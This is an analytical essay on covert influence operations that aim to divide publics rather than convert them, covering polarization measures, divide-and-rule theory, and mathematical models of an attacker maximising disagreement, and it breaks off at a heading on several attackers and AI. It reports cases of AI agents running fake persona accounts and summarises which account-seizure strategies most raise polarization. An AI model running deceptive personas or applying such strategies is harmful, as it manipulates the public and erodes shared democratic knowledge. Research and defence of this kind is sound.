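# Influence operations that aim to divide, and what cheap language models change

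## What it means to aim at division rather than conversion

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to affect what a public thinks or does, and a covert one hides who is behind it. Governments, political parties and firms for hire all run covert operations. Some operations don't fit well with the usual picture of propaganda for a cause, in which the operator tries to persuade the public to support a candidate or oppose a policy. The New York Times described one in September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, had put roughly 1,000 fake accounts under the control of AI, and with an election approaching, the accounts posted both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye replied that it runs no influence campaigns and was doing defensive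 research, which may be true. But if someone did use such accounts to influence the public, counting the voters they won for Netanyahu would miss any effect they had on how each side regarded the other, which might be their main effect.

The accounts in that story ran on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage, which lets it write, translate and hold a conversation. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. In an influence operation, a model can draft posts in the voice of an invented person, translate them and reword them so that no two look alike. US officials told the Times that agents had handled every stage of some campaigns, from opening accounts to coordinating the message. Drawing on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, Axios'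 *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company appeared to use AI to mine social media profiles and adapt its content in real time.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence as of October 2026 that fully autonomous "swarms" of agents were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which humans contribute strategy, local knowledge and access to platforms, and use models to add volume and variety. This probably conflicts less with the officials' account than it seems to, because a person can still choose a campaign's target and purpose even if software carries out each stage. This section defines that purpose.

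### Conversion, division and the aims beside them

*Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) catalogues 76 foreign and 20 domestic operations that began between 2011 and 2019. It includes an operation if a state (or the ruling party of an autocracy) coordinated it, if it sought to affect a specific aspect of politics, and if it produced content designed to look native to the target country. Under this definition, deception concerns the source of a message, so a true statement is deceptive if an operator posts it under an invented identity, or persona.

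Martin and colleagues also recorded what each operation was trying to do. They coded it as persuasion when the goal appeared to be to shift the median voter in one identifiable direction, and as polarization when the operator worked on both sides of an issue to move people to the extremes. They observe that persuasion moves the middle of the distribution of opinion, while polarization affects its variance. Conversion, like persuasion, aims to move an audience toward a particular belief, candidate or policy. Division aims to increase hostility, distance or distrust between groups, whichever side gains. It is broader than polarization, because two groups can come to loathe each other without either changing its mind about anything.

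Martin and colleagues found persuasion in 74% of the foreign operations and polarization in 11%, and they found no polarization in the domestic ones. They took this as evidence against the idea that influence operations mostly work to polarize, which is fair for the years they cover. But they counted an operation as polarizing only if it pushed in two opposite directions. An operation that stirred up hatred from one side only would be coded as persuasion, or as defamation, which they found in 72% of foreign operations (one operation could carry several codes).

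Division is easy to confuse with other aims, such as vote suppression. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes content tailored to keep groups apart as one danger among several, and discusses vote suppression separately. An operator who convinces one party's supporters that their votes are pointless lowers turnout, but may not change how those supporters feel about the other party.

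An operator may instead try to spread distrust of institutions such as electoral commissions, courts or statistics bureaus, an aim that Martin and colleagues coded separately. Both camps might lose faith in the same court at the same rate, and their shared distrust might even give them something to agree on. An operator can also wear people out without making them dislike each other, by filling their feeds with so much machine-written chatter that they struggle to find human conversation and withdraw.

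In practice these aims overlap. If only the losing camp stops believing the vote count, distrust of an institution also becomes a dispute between groups. But the aims are worth distinguishing because they have different effects. Voter suppression shows up in turnout, institutional distrust in survey answers about courts and commissions, and exhaustion in people speaking up less. None of these is a measure of hostility between groups.

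### One side, two sides

In a two-sided operation, a single operator runs accounts that support opposing sides of the same conflict, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did in the United States. Being two-sided is neither necessary nor sufficient for an operation to count as aiming at division.

An operator can set people against each other without running accounts on both sides. Gallacher and Heerdink (2019), in *Measuring the effect of Russian Internet Research Agency information operations*, describe two ways to do this. The operator can enter a like-minded community and spread ugly messages about outsiders, who aren't there to object. Or the operator can pose as a member of a group the audience already dislikes and be as obnoxious as possible, so that the audience thinks worse of the whole group. For example, a hundred accounts could all pose as cyclists and insult drivers. Every post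 would take the cyclists' side, but the posts would not win any drivers over, and the operator would not intend them to.

Real cases are harder to classify than that of the cyclists. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of accounts, likely from China, that had used ChatGPT to produce posts, comments and cartoons about US tariffs and data centres. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) presents the campaigns as tests of AI tools for amplifying divisions that Americans already had, and adds that they do not appear to have worked. That reading is reasonable, but China also competes with the United States in AI and may care directly about what Americans decide on data centres, so the same comments could serve to divide Americans or to influence their decisions.

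Backing more than one side is not enough to show that an operator wants division, because there are other reasons to do it. Martin and colleagues report that in Madagascar's 2018 presidential election Russia supported several candidates, each as he became the frontrunner, apparently to be on good terms with the winner. According to the IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, dozens of marketing groups specialise in online content and some have begun to run political influence efforts. Such a firm could have clients who oppose each other. An operator might also post on both sides to gather followers for later use, or to test software, as IntelEye says it did. To conclude that an operator wanted division, an investigator needs further evidence, such as instructions from inside the operation or a pattern in the posts that these other motives would not produce.

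### Three kinds of polarization

If an influence operation aims to divide, its success should appear as polarization. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues distinguish nine phenomena that go by that name and suggest a measure for each. Three broader kinds matter most for influence operations.

Ideological polarization is the distance between groups' positions on issues. To measure it, researchers ask people to place themselves on a scale, say from 0 for one extreme view of immigration to 100 for the other. The obvious statistic is the distance between the group averages. *Group Based Approach to Measuring Polarization* also includes how concentrated opinion is within each group, so two groups become more polarized when the members of each agree more with one another, even if the averages stay the same.

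Affective polarization is dislike of the other side. It is usually measured with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 for no particular feeling. The usual index is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other party. University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* charts the American figures from 1978 to 2024. Over that period, warmth toward one's own party hardly changed, from 70.7 to 70.1, while warmth toward the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The gap grew from about 23 points to about 50.

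These ratings depend partly on how the survey is done. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) gives the 2024 rating of the other party as 26 among people who spoke to an interviewer, and notes that people who fill in the form themselves rate it 6 to 8 points lower. Apparently some people soften their views in front of a stranger. The article also warns against reading a low rating as hatred, since the question covers only favourable and warm feelings, and against assuming that respondents have their neighbours in mind. Many seem to think of the party's leaders and activists instead.

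Thermometers are also standard outside the United States, and *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* uses them with measures adapted to countries that have many parties. Other surveys use social-distance scales, which ask how comfortable a person would be with, for example, an in-law from the other party. These instruments are not interchangeable. Bankert and Zingher (2026) compared several measures of affective polarization in one dataset and found that they do not all relate to strength of partisanship in the same way. An operation's effect might therefore show up on one measure but not another.

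Perceived polarization is how extreme or hostile people believe the other side to be, accurately or not. Researchers measure it by asking members of each group to guess the other group's views. They can use the guesses alone to measure how far apart people think the groups are, or compare them with the other group's real answers to measure how inaccurate the guesses are.

People's feelings about the other party and their perceptions of how far apart the parties are can change while their own opinions stay the same. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 American partisans discussed a political issue with a chatbot. The experiment varied separately which party the chatbot spoke for and whether it agreed with the participant. When a chatbot from the other party agreed, affective polarization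 was 5.3 points lower than when a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed, and the perceived gap between the parties on the issue was 9.6 points lower. Both measures had averaged just under 50 before the conversations. Participants' own positions became neither more nor less extreme. Nearly all the effects had vanished a month later, and they were toward less division, so the experiment does not show what a hostile operator could achieve.

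The same experiment shows a weakness in the thermometer index. When a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed, the index also fell, by 3.1 points, but mainly because participants cooled toward their own party rather than warming toward the other. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) avoids this problem by using warmth toward the other party as its primary measure and reporting the index separately. Studies of divisive operations face the reverse problem, since the index would rise even if people only grew warmer toward their own party.

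### What an average can hide

A small calculation shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a population has two equal-sized camps, and opinions are scored on a 100-point scale. One camp averages 40 and the other 60, so the overall mean is 50. Within each camp, the variance (the average squared distance from the camp's mean) is 100.

The total variance is the variance within the camps plus the variance between them. Each camp's mean lies 10 points from the overall mean, so the variance between camps is 10² = 100. Adding the variance of 100 within the camps gives a total of 200. If an operator pushes each camp 2 points outward, to 38 and 62, the variance between camps rises to 12² = 144 and the total rises 22% to 244. The overall mean is still 50, so a researcher who tests only for a shift in the average finds no change.

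A one-sided operation can do the same damage as a two-sided one. The table compares the two-sided push with a push on the upper camp alone and with conversion, in which everyone moves in the same direction. The variance within each camp stays at 100 throughout.

| What happens | Camp means | Overall mean | Variance between camps | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 and 60 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
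| Both camps move 2 points outward | 38 and 62 | 50 | 144 | 244 |
| Only the upper camp moves, by 4 points | 40 and 64 | 52 | 144 | 244 |
| Everyone moves up 2 points | 42 and 62 | 52 | 100 | 200 |

The overall mean rises by 2 points in both of the last two rows, but the camps drift apart in only one of them, so a researcher cannot tell from the mean alone whether this has happened.

Watching the total variance is not enough either. Suppose the camps move out to 38 and 62 as before, but views within each camp also grow more alike, so that the variance within each drops from 100 to 56. The total is 144 + 56 = 200, the same as at the start, although the difference between the camps now accounts for 72% of it instead of half. To see this, a researcher has to know who belonged to which camp before the operation started and follow the camps separately.

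Hostility affects averages differently than positions on an issue do. If each camp's rating of the other falls by 2 degrees on the feeling thermometer, the average rating of the opposing side also falls by 2 degrees, and a comparison of averages will detect the drop if the sample is large enough. But researchers will miss it if they ask people only about the candidate or the policy.

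## Why a rival might want a divided opponent

The oldest explanation for why a government would want foreigners to hate each other is that people who are busy fighting each other cannot unite against a third party. The gain is less obvious than when a government helps a friendly candidate win an election abroad and can hope for something in return.

### Divide and rule

*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, 2004) uses a model to explain how rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire could rob almost everyone and still keep power. In the model, two groups of producers both want the ruler gone, but they can depose the ruler only if they act together. If one group proposes this, the ruler can tax that group punitively and offer the proceeds to the other in return for its support. Each group expects the other to take the money, so neither makes the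 proposal, and the ruler goes on robbing both without paying the bribe.

Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009), in *Divide and Conquer*, describe third parties who would lose if others cooperated, and who prevent it by sabotaging communication, paying bribes or imposing penalties. One of their settings is the stag hunt, a standard game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for the stag alone yields nothing. A hunter who thinks the other will turn up with probability p expects 4p from the stag, so hunting it is better only if p is above 0.75. If an outsider spreads a rumour that lowers each hunter's p from 0.8 to 0.7, both go after hares. The rumour makes them trust each other less without changing what they want or how much they value hunting together.

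Two political parties might likewise favour sanctions on a country that has invaded its neighbour. Sanctions raise fuel prices, so each party will vote for them only if it trusts the other not to exploit those prices at the next election. The invader can therefore prevent sanctions by making each party distrust the other, without convincing anyone that the invasion was justified.

Division can work even when the victims have no such problem of trust. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker who moves against one victim while a bystander watches whether that victim fights back, then decides whether to help the victim. A bystander who knew she was next would help, and the first victim, expecting this, would fight. The bystander therefore stays out only if she thinks she may not be a target.

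The second victim compares two expected losses. Suppose she would lose 100 if conquered and 20 from fighting, and the attacker beats the two victims together 30% of the time. Her expected loss is 0.3 × 100 + 20 = 50 if she joins the fight, and 100 times the probability that she is next if she stays out. She therefore stays out if she puts that probability at a half or less. The first victim then surrenders, because fighting alone would be worse.

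Oddly, a higher cost of attacking can make this easier. In the simplest version of the model, the attacker values each victim at somewhere between 0 and 1, everyone knows which victim is worth more, and all combinations are equally likely. If each attack costs c and the first victim is sure to surrender, the probability that the bystander is also worth attacking is (1 − c)/(1 + c). At c = 0.2 that is about 0.67, so she joins. At c = 0.5 it is about 0.33, and she can reasonably stay out, because an attacker who pays so high a price probably has some special grievance against the first victim. (Joint resistance is also possible at that cost, so division isn't inevitable.)

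These models leave out what the divider loses from the quarrel. *Social Conflict and the Predatory State* (Kenkel 2023) examines whether a ruler who lives off a society gains or loses from its divisions. In an earlier working paper on the question, summarised by the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kenkel models groups that divide their effort between producing things, resisting a conqueror and fighting each other. Infighting lets the conqueror take a larger share of what the groups produce, but they produce less, and the second effect is generally larger. Conquerors therefore gain from exploiting divisions that already exist, but they would usually prefer a united population and have no reason to create new divisions. The exception is a territory where people produce little and the wealth comes from natural resources.

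A foreign rival is closer to that exception, since it doesn't depend on taxing its opponent's citizens. Russia loses little if Americans waste their energy fighting each other. China sells a great deal to the United States and has more to lose from serious disorder there, so Kenkel's objection partly applies to China.

### From alliances to parties

States also use wedge strategies, which aim to keep a hostile alliance from forming or to break up an existing one. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, Crawford (2011) argues that the wedge strategies likely to matter rely on selective accommodation, in which a state offers concessions to one potential enemy to isolate another. Germany courted the Soviet Union this way in 1939, and Britain tried it with Italy in the late 1930s. Yasuhiro Izumikawa objects that many states have also used coercion to divide their opponents. In his account, states usually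 prefer rewards but turn to threats when the danger looks grave.

Mikael Wigell's *Hybrid interference as a wedge strategy* (2019) applies the idea within a country. It treats disinformation, secret diplomacy and economic pressure as ways to split a target society and so weaken its ability to resist. Concealment lets the divider deny involvement and keeps the target from noticing the extent of the danger.

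The analogy has problems, though. An ally that defects takes its army with it, but a government still commands its whole army when half of its voters come to loathe the other half. Crawford's dividers can also offer concessions, such as territory or a promise of neutrality, while the operator of a fake account has none to make. The later evidence, in *The Power to Divide* (Crawford 2022), comes from alliance diplomacy around the two world wars. We can learn a good deal from it about how Russia or China might split the United States from its allies, but rather little about whether fake activists weaken a state.

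The idea applies better where a government needs both parties to agree, as it does when responding to interference. Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist at Stanford, makes this point in a passage that the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, quotes. Virtually every American felt attacked after September 11, 2001, but Russia's interference in 2016 created partisan winners and losers, so Republicans had a political interest in playing it down and Democrats in playing it up. In a Gallup poll that Schultz cites, 69% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said that Donald Trump had done nothing wrong with regard to Russia's actions. Republicans were like the bystander in Che and colleagues' model, except that they had gained from the attack and so had even less reason to help resist it.

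But the parties did respond together in July 2017, when the Senate voted 98–2 for a law that tightened sanctions on Russia and limited the president's power to lift them.

Russia's motive in this case is also uncertain. Schultz describes an intervention that benefited one candidate, and Russia may simply have wanted a friendly president, with division as a by-product. Wanting a friendly president can conflict with wanting a divided opponent, because the president is useful only if he can make concessions. That may be harder if his opponents regard him as a puppet of the country that helped him.

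An operator may also post about divisive topics mainly to build an audience for other messages. The Alliance for Securing Democracy tracked roughly 600 Twitter accounts that it linked to Russia and found that they posted about whatever Americans were arguing about that day, but that Ukraine and Syria were among their five most-discussed topics over a year. This is weak evidence about what Russian operators did, because the sample included accounts that researchers only suspected of links to Russia. But an account that has earned its followers' trust by insulting the other party is well placed to promote Moscow's view of Syria to them.

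### What polarization does to foreign policy

A rival could gain from a divided opponent even if it had no need to split a coalition. Schultz argues that polarization makes it harder for the United States to take risks abroad with bipartisan backing, learn from failures when the parties disagree about what went wrong, and make commitments that outlast a change of president.

Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, develops the argument in *Polarization and International Politics* (2025). The book starts from the premise that democracies have advantages abroad: their policies are stable, their threats are credible and they keep their promises to allies. They have these advantages because voters, legislatures and opposition parties constrain their leaders. Extreme polarization weakens these constraints, since voters care more about their side winning and legislators stop checking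 a president from their own party. A polarized democracy should therefore become a less steady opponent and a less reliable ally.

*Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026) describes an experiment that tests the part of the argument about voters. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to read about imaginary crises with an adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half Trump. People tended to approve of a policy when it came from their own party's president and disapprove of the same policy when it came from the other party's, and strong partisans did so more. This is good evidence that party loyalty affects how people judge a president's conduct abroad, but it does not show that an increase in hostility would change what presidents do, because nobody can randomly assign a country to become more polarized.

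Myrick relies on cases for that step. While Barack Obama's administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, the Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later president could easily reverse any deal. The administration concluded the deal without bipartisan support, and Trump withdrew from it. In an interview for Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026), Myrick adds the example of Ukraine. Both parties broadly supported Joe Biden's first response to Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but that consensus was breaking down within six to twelve months.

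All this may exaggerate how partisan American foreign policy has become. In a Social Science Research Council analysis of 678 prominent foreign policy votes in Congress between 1991 and 2014, at least 90% of one party opposed at least 90% of the other in only 4% of votes, while 56% had overwhelming support from both. Those figures are old, and Congress chooses what to vote on, so some of the worst disagreements may never have reached a vote. But Friedman (2024) makes a similar argument about more recent disputes, arguing that the United States now pursues goals well beyond those the parties shared under Truman and Eisenhower, and that disagreements over the newer goals don't show that either party has abandoned the old commitments.

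Myrick herself lists sanctions on hostile governments, investment in technological competition and defence spending among the areas that both parties still support. These are presumably the policies that Russia and China would most like to weaken, and polarization has so far been a poor way to do it.

A divided opponent can also be more dangerous. In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. About three-quarters of Republicans approved and about three-quarters of Democrats disapproved, and Myrick notes that hardly any Republican legislators were willing to call it executive overreach. In April she wrote that Trump had entered a war with Iran without any real constraint from Congress or the public. If she is right, polarization removed a constraint that might have protected Iran. American polarization had already hurt Iran once, when the nuclear deal collapsed.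 A rival that hopes to paralyse its opponent could instead face one that acts suddenly and can't make a lasting bargain afterwards.

### Attacks on shared beliefs

In *Information Attacks on Democracies*, a summary of their paper *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) begin by asking why the same disinformation campaigns help to stabilise Russia and destabilise the United States.

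One answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of political knowledge. Contested knowledge covers the things people argue about, such as how high taxes should be or who ought to govern. Common knowledge covers what nearly everyone accepts and believes others accept too: who the political actors are, who holds power now, how elections work and that votes count. A democracy can tolerate, and even benefit from, a lot of disagreement about contested knowledge. But if enough people who lose an election stop believing that they really lost and that they will get another chance, they have little reason to accept the result.

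An autocratic ruler needs everyone to know who is in charge, but benefits when citizens don't know how many of their neighbours are unhappy or who might lead them. A flood of contradictory stories helps the ruler by making it harder for opponents to find each other. In a democracy, the same flood leaves people unsure what their fellow citizens think and whether the votes were counted honestly.

This is the best explanation so far of why an operator might run accounts on several sides without caring who wins. If some of the loudest activists in every camp are fake, citizens in each camp can no longer tell what the others want. But the explanation does not show why an operator would want hostility, since two parties may detest each other and still agree on who won.

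The theory applies at least as well to people inside the country. A defeated president who says the election was stolen reaches far more people than a few hundred personas do, and his supporters already trust him. Schneier and Farrell (2018), in *Information Attacks against Democracies*, argue that democracies should treat such attacks by insiders as just as threatening as attacks by foreigners. Local politicians also have their own motive for dividing people. Alder and Wang (2014), in *Divide and Rule*, model political elites who start ethnic conflicts because a society whose groups don't trust each other is less able to remove those elites from power.

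Domestic causes probably explain much more of America's divisions than foreign ones do. Partisans' dislike of each other had been growing for decades before troll farms existed. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which takes Russian interference very seriously, says that the accounts it studied created none of the divisions they exploited, and that on domestic subjects they mostly linked to American websites. Exploiting old divisions can still be rational, as it is in Kenkel's model, but a country's polarization is not evidence that an operation against it succeeded.

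### Cheap, but hard to control

If the expected gain is so uncertain, division may appeal mainly because it is cheap to attempt. Jill Kastner and William Wohlforth's *A Measure Short of War* (2025) traces several centuries of subversion, in which one state interferes in another's domestic politics to weaken it or change its course. Great powers keep returning to subversion because it costs much less than war and they can often deny it. But it rarely achieves a great deal by itself, and a strong target can retaliate. On this view, a small chance of weakening a rival is reason enough to try if the attempt costs almost nothing and the rival is unlikely to hit back hard, even if the government has no good theory of how division will help.

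In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Lennart Maschmeyer (2021) explains why subversion tends to disappoint. Subversion secretly turns someone else's system against them. An operator wants it to be fast, intense and under control, but improving one of these usually makes the others worse. An operator in a hurry has less time to study the target, so the effects are likely to be weak or unpredictable. More intense effects are harder to contain and more likely to expose the operation. Maschmeyer examined five major disruptive cyber operations in the Russia-Ukraine conflict and found that the trilemma limited the strategic value of all five. NotPetya, malware that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and damaged Russian companies too.

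Maschmeyer's evidence concerns hacking, so it applies to fake activists only by analogy. But control is probably a worse problem with people than with computers. A programmer can test malware on a copy of the target's network, but an operator can't test in advance whether angrier American voters will produce a deadlocked Congress or an unrestrained president. An operator who backs one candidate at least knows which outcome they want.

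Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Active Measures* (2020) and later writing that operators exaggerate their achievements to the people who pay them. Journalists, researchers and officials in the target country often exaggerate them too, since a formidable enemy makes a better story and a better case for funding. The resulting fear does damage that the operators' posts could not have done themselves, because people who believe that hidden foreigners are steering their debates start to suspect that real opponents are fake and real election results are fraudulent.

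Under Farrell and Schneier's theory, a rival might weaken a democracy by convincing its citizens that manipulation is everywhere, because that belief erodes the common knowledge a democracy relies on, whether or not the belief is true. Someone at the Internet Research Agency may have recognized this. The Alliance for Securing Democracy reports that in February 2018 @fighttoresist, a left-leaning persona run from the agency, was warning its followers that Trump would not stop Russian meddling in the midterm elections.

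Rid's argument is hard to test because exposure usually comes after an operation, so either could have caused a later rise in distrust. The argument also doesn't imply that governments should keep quiet, since platforms and voters can't do much about accounts they have never heard of. Farrell and Schneier, in *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, advise defenders to consider how a countermeasure affects public beliefs about the system, as well as whether it strengthens the system. By that standard, an official who announces that Russia is interfering in an election should also say how many accounts were involved and, if few people saw them, say so.

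## Mathematical models of an actor who maximises disagreement

How much a few hundred fake accounts can divide people depends partly on how those people respond to each other. Since about 2020, computer scientists have studied this in model societies, where everyone follows a simple rule for forming opinions and an attacker tries to create as much disagreement as possible. The models give exact limits on what the attacker can do, but these apply to real people only if they behave roughly as the rule assumes.

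### Inner and voiced opinions

Most of these models build on one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has a fixed inner opinion s and a voiced opinion z that can change. In each round, people voice a weighted average of their inner opinion and the opinions their contacts voiced in the previous round. The inner opinion has a weight of 1, and each contact's opinion has a weight w equal to the strength of the tie.

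Suppose two people have inner opinions of −1 and 1 and a tie of strength 1. They start by voicing their inner opinions. In each later round, each person voices the average of their own inner opinion and what the other person voiced in the previous round. The second person voices 1, 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 in the first five rounds and eventually settles at 1/3. The first person settles at −1/3.

Once the voices have settled, every person i satisfies

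zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ) = sᵢ

For everyone at once, this is (I + L)z = s, or z = (I + L)⁻¹s, where I is the identity matrix and L is the network's Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry of L is the total strength of one person's ties, and the entry in row i, column j is −wᵢⱼ when i and j differ.

The attack models borrow two measures from *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017), which aimed to keep both low. Polarization is the sum of the squared distances between each person's voiced opinion and the mean, Σ(zᵢ − z̄)². Disagreement is calculated only between people who know each other, by multiplying the squared gap between their voiced opinions by the strength of their tie and adding up the results for all ties. Both measures are based on positions on an issue, so neither directly measures hostility.

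### Dividing people without changing their minds

In the two-person example, the voiced opinions settle at ±1/(1 + 2w). The table shows what happens if the tie weakens or the inner opinions become more extreme.

| What happens | Inner opinions | Tie strength | Voiced opinions | Polarization | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | ±1 | 1 | ±0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| The tie weakens by half | ±1 | 0.5 | ±0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
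| The tie disappears | ±1 | 0 | ±1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Inner opinions move outward | ±1.5 | 1 | ±0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Halving the strength of the tie has the same effect on what the two people say as pushing their inner opinions out to ±1.5. An operator can therefore polarize a conversation by getting people to listen to each other less. Their inner opinions don't change, so a researcher who measured only those would miss the effect.

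Disagreement falls to zero when the tie disappears, because the two people are no longer in contact. *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks* (2019) suggests reducing division by strengthening everyone's ties. In the two-person case, this always lowers polarization, but it lowers disagreement only once the tie's strength exceeds 0.5.

The formula also applies to two camps of any size, if everyone in a camp has the same inner opinion and w is the total strength of each person's ties to the other camp. The strategy then looks less promising for a small operation, because an operator who managed to weaken every tie between the camps by 1%, starting from w = 1, would raise polarization by only about 1.3%.

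It is also unclear whether weaker ties polarize people. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) cites work on both sides. Coscia and Rossi (2022) modelled users who unfriend people they disagree with and found that this can increase polarization. Törnberg (2022) argued that social networks polarize people by increasing their contact with people outside their local communities.

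The Friedkin–Johnsen model can't reproduce Törnberg's result through hostility, because hearing someone always moves the listener's opinion closer to theirs. In the model, a driver who reads a hundred posts by obnoxious cyclists moves toward the cyclists' position. The model therefore can't represent posing as a hateful member of the other side, which is one of the most obvious ways to divide people.

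Some evidence supports the averaging rule. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of the model on small groups, book clubs, online data and the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement. But negotiators and book club members usually have some reason to want to agree, which strangers arguing about abortion often lack.

### An attacker who starts from consensus

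Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, start with a society in complete agreement, where every inner opinion is 0. An attacker then shifts people's inner opinions, for instance with fake news or targeted advertisements. The squares of the shifts can add up to at most R², where R is the attacker's budget. People then talk to each other until their voiced opinions settle.

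Disagreement cannot exceed R²/4 in any network, however the attacker spends the budget, because people influence each other through the same ties across which they disagree. Weak ties give people little contact across which to disagree, while strong ties lead them to average away most of their differences. In the two-person example, R² is 2, so the limit is 0.5, which the pair reaches when the tie strength is 0.5.

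The attacker's best plan depends on how much weight people give to each other's opinions. When they give little, the attacker does best to set immediate contacts against each other. Such differences soon disappear when people give each other a lot of weight, so the attacker then does better to find two communities with few ties between them and push those apart. Polarization and disagreement combined cannot exceed R²/(1 + λ₂), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. λ₂ is low, and the limit therefore high, when a network splits easily into two parts, so a society made up of two separate communities is vulnerable even if they have agreed about everything so far.

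Gaitonde and colleagues also consider an attacker who only wants to move people as far as possible from where they started. The best plan is then to push everyone the same way, and the shape of the network makes no difference. If the attacker shifts both people in the example to 1, they both voice 1. If the attacker shifts them to 1 and −1, with a tie of strength 1 between them, they voice only 1/3 and −1/3. In this model, converting people is easier than dividing them, because conversation pulls them toward each other but not toward their old views.

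That comparison depends on the initial consensus. In a country that is already divided, converting everyone means pushing many people against their inclinations, which probably takes more effort than pushing them further the way they already lean.

The same push also looks more damaging when people are already divided. Pushing each of two people's inner opinions outward by 0.5 adds 0.06 to polarization if they began in agreement, and 0.28 if they began at ±1. Each expressed opinion moves by a sixth of a point in both cases, and the increases differ only because the polarization measure squares distances. Data would be needed to tell whether harm grows in the same way, and so whether a bitter argument is easier to make worse.

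The limit of R²/4 also assumes that people disagree with the same people they listen to. Gaitonde and colleagues relax this by using one network for forming opinions, such as social media, and another for measuring disagreement, such as contacts at work. Suppose the two people in the example never meet online but share an office, where their tie is 1. They don't influence each other's opinions, so they voice −1 and 1, and the disagreement in the office is 4 instead of 0.44. An attacker can occasionally do slightly worse when the networks differ, but Gaitonde and colleagues regard those cases as unusual. The difference between networks is a plausible reason why online operations might do more harm than the basic model implies. However, the paper is purely theoretical and does not measure how much the two networks differ for any real population.

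### An attacker with a limited number of accounts

In *Network disruption* (Chen and Rácz, 2020), people can disagree from the start, and the attacker can take over k existing accounts. Opinions run from 0 to 1. The attacker can set the inner opinions of the seized accounts anywhere in that range, but always does best by choosing 0 or 1.

In their smallest example, two people with a tie of 1 both start at 0.5. If the attacker seizes one account and sets it to 0, disagreement rises from 0 to 1/36. If the attacker seizes both and sets them to opposite extremes, it rises to 1/9, four times as much. But the attacker then controls both people and has nobody left to influence, so the larger increase is not an argument for a two-sided operation.

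The same problem affects the results for real networks. Chen and Rácz simulated attacks on 548 Twitter users who had discussed the 2013 Delhi election and on 556 Reddit users who had posted about politics. With 20 accounts, about 3.6% of the total, an attacker who chose each account for the largest immediate gain raised polarization from 0.29 to 2.34 on Twitter and from 0.07 to 0.72 on Reddit.

These eightfold and tenfold increases start from very small values. A polarization of 0.29 among 548 people means that voiced opinions typically lay about 0.02 from the mean, and after the attack they still lay only about 0.07 from it. The totals also include the seized accounts. If those 20 accounts ended up about 0.32 from the mean, they alone would explain the entire rise on Twitter.

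Chen and Rácz also prove that k accounts can raise polarization by at most 3k, and disagreement by at most 8k times the total tie strength of the best-connected person. Suppose an operator seizes 1,000 accounts, about as many as IntelEye reportedly ran, in a network of a million people whose voiced opinions have a standard deviation of 0.2. Polarization can rise by at most 3,000, or 0.003 per person, so the variance rises from 0.040 to at most 0.043 and the standard deviation from 0.20 to at most about 0.21.

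This limit depends on ties that work equally in both directions, which ensure that any one account's influence, added up over everyone in the network, is always 1. On a platform where a persona can have 100,000 followers and follow nobody, one account's total influence can be far larger, and the limit may not hold.

Simply picking the people closest to the average opinion and moving them to whichever extreme did more damage was often nearly as effective as the more careful method. *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (Tu, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) finds that attackers who know only who is connected to whom can still sow discord. But an attacker does need to know roughly who is on which side. Chen and Rácz found that seizing accounts at random in an artificial network with two opposed communities, and giving them random extreme opinions, lowered polarization,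 probably because some of the accounts ended up arguing the other side's case inside each community.

### Several attackers, and AI

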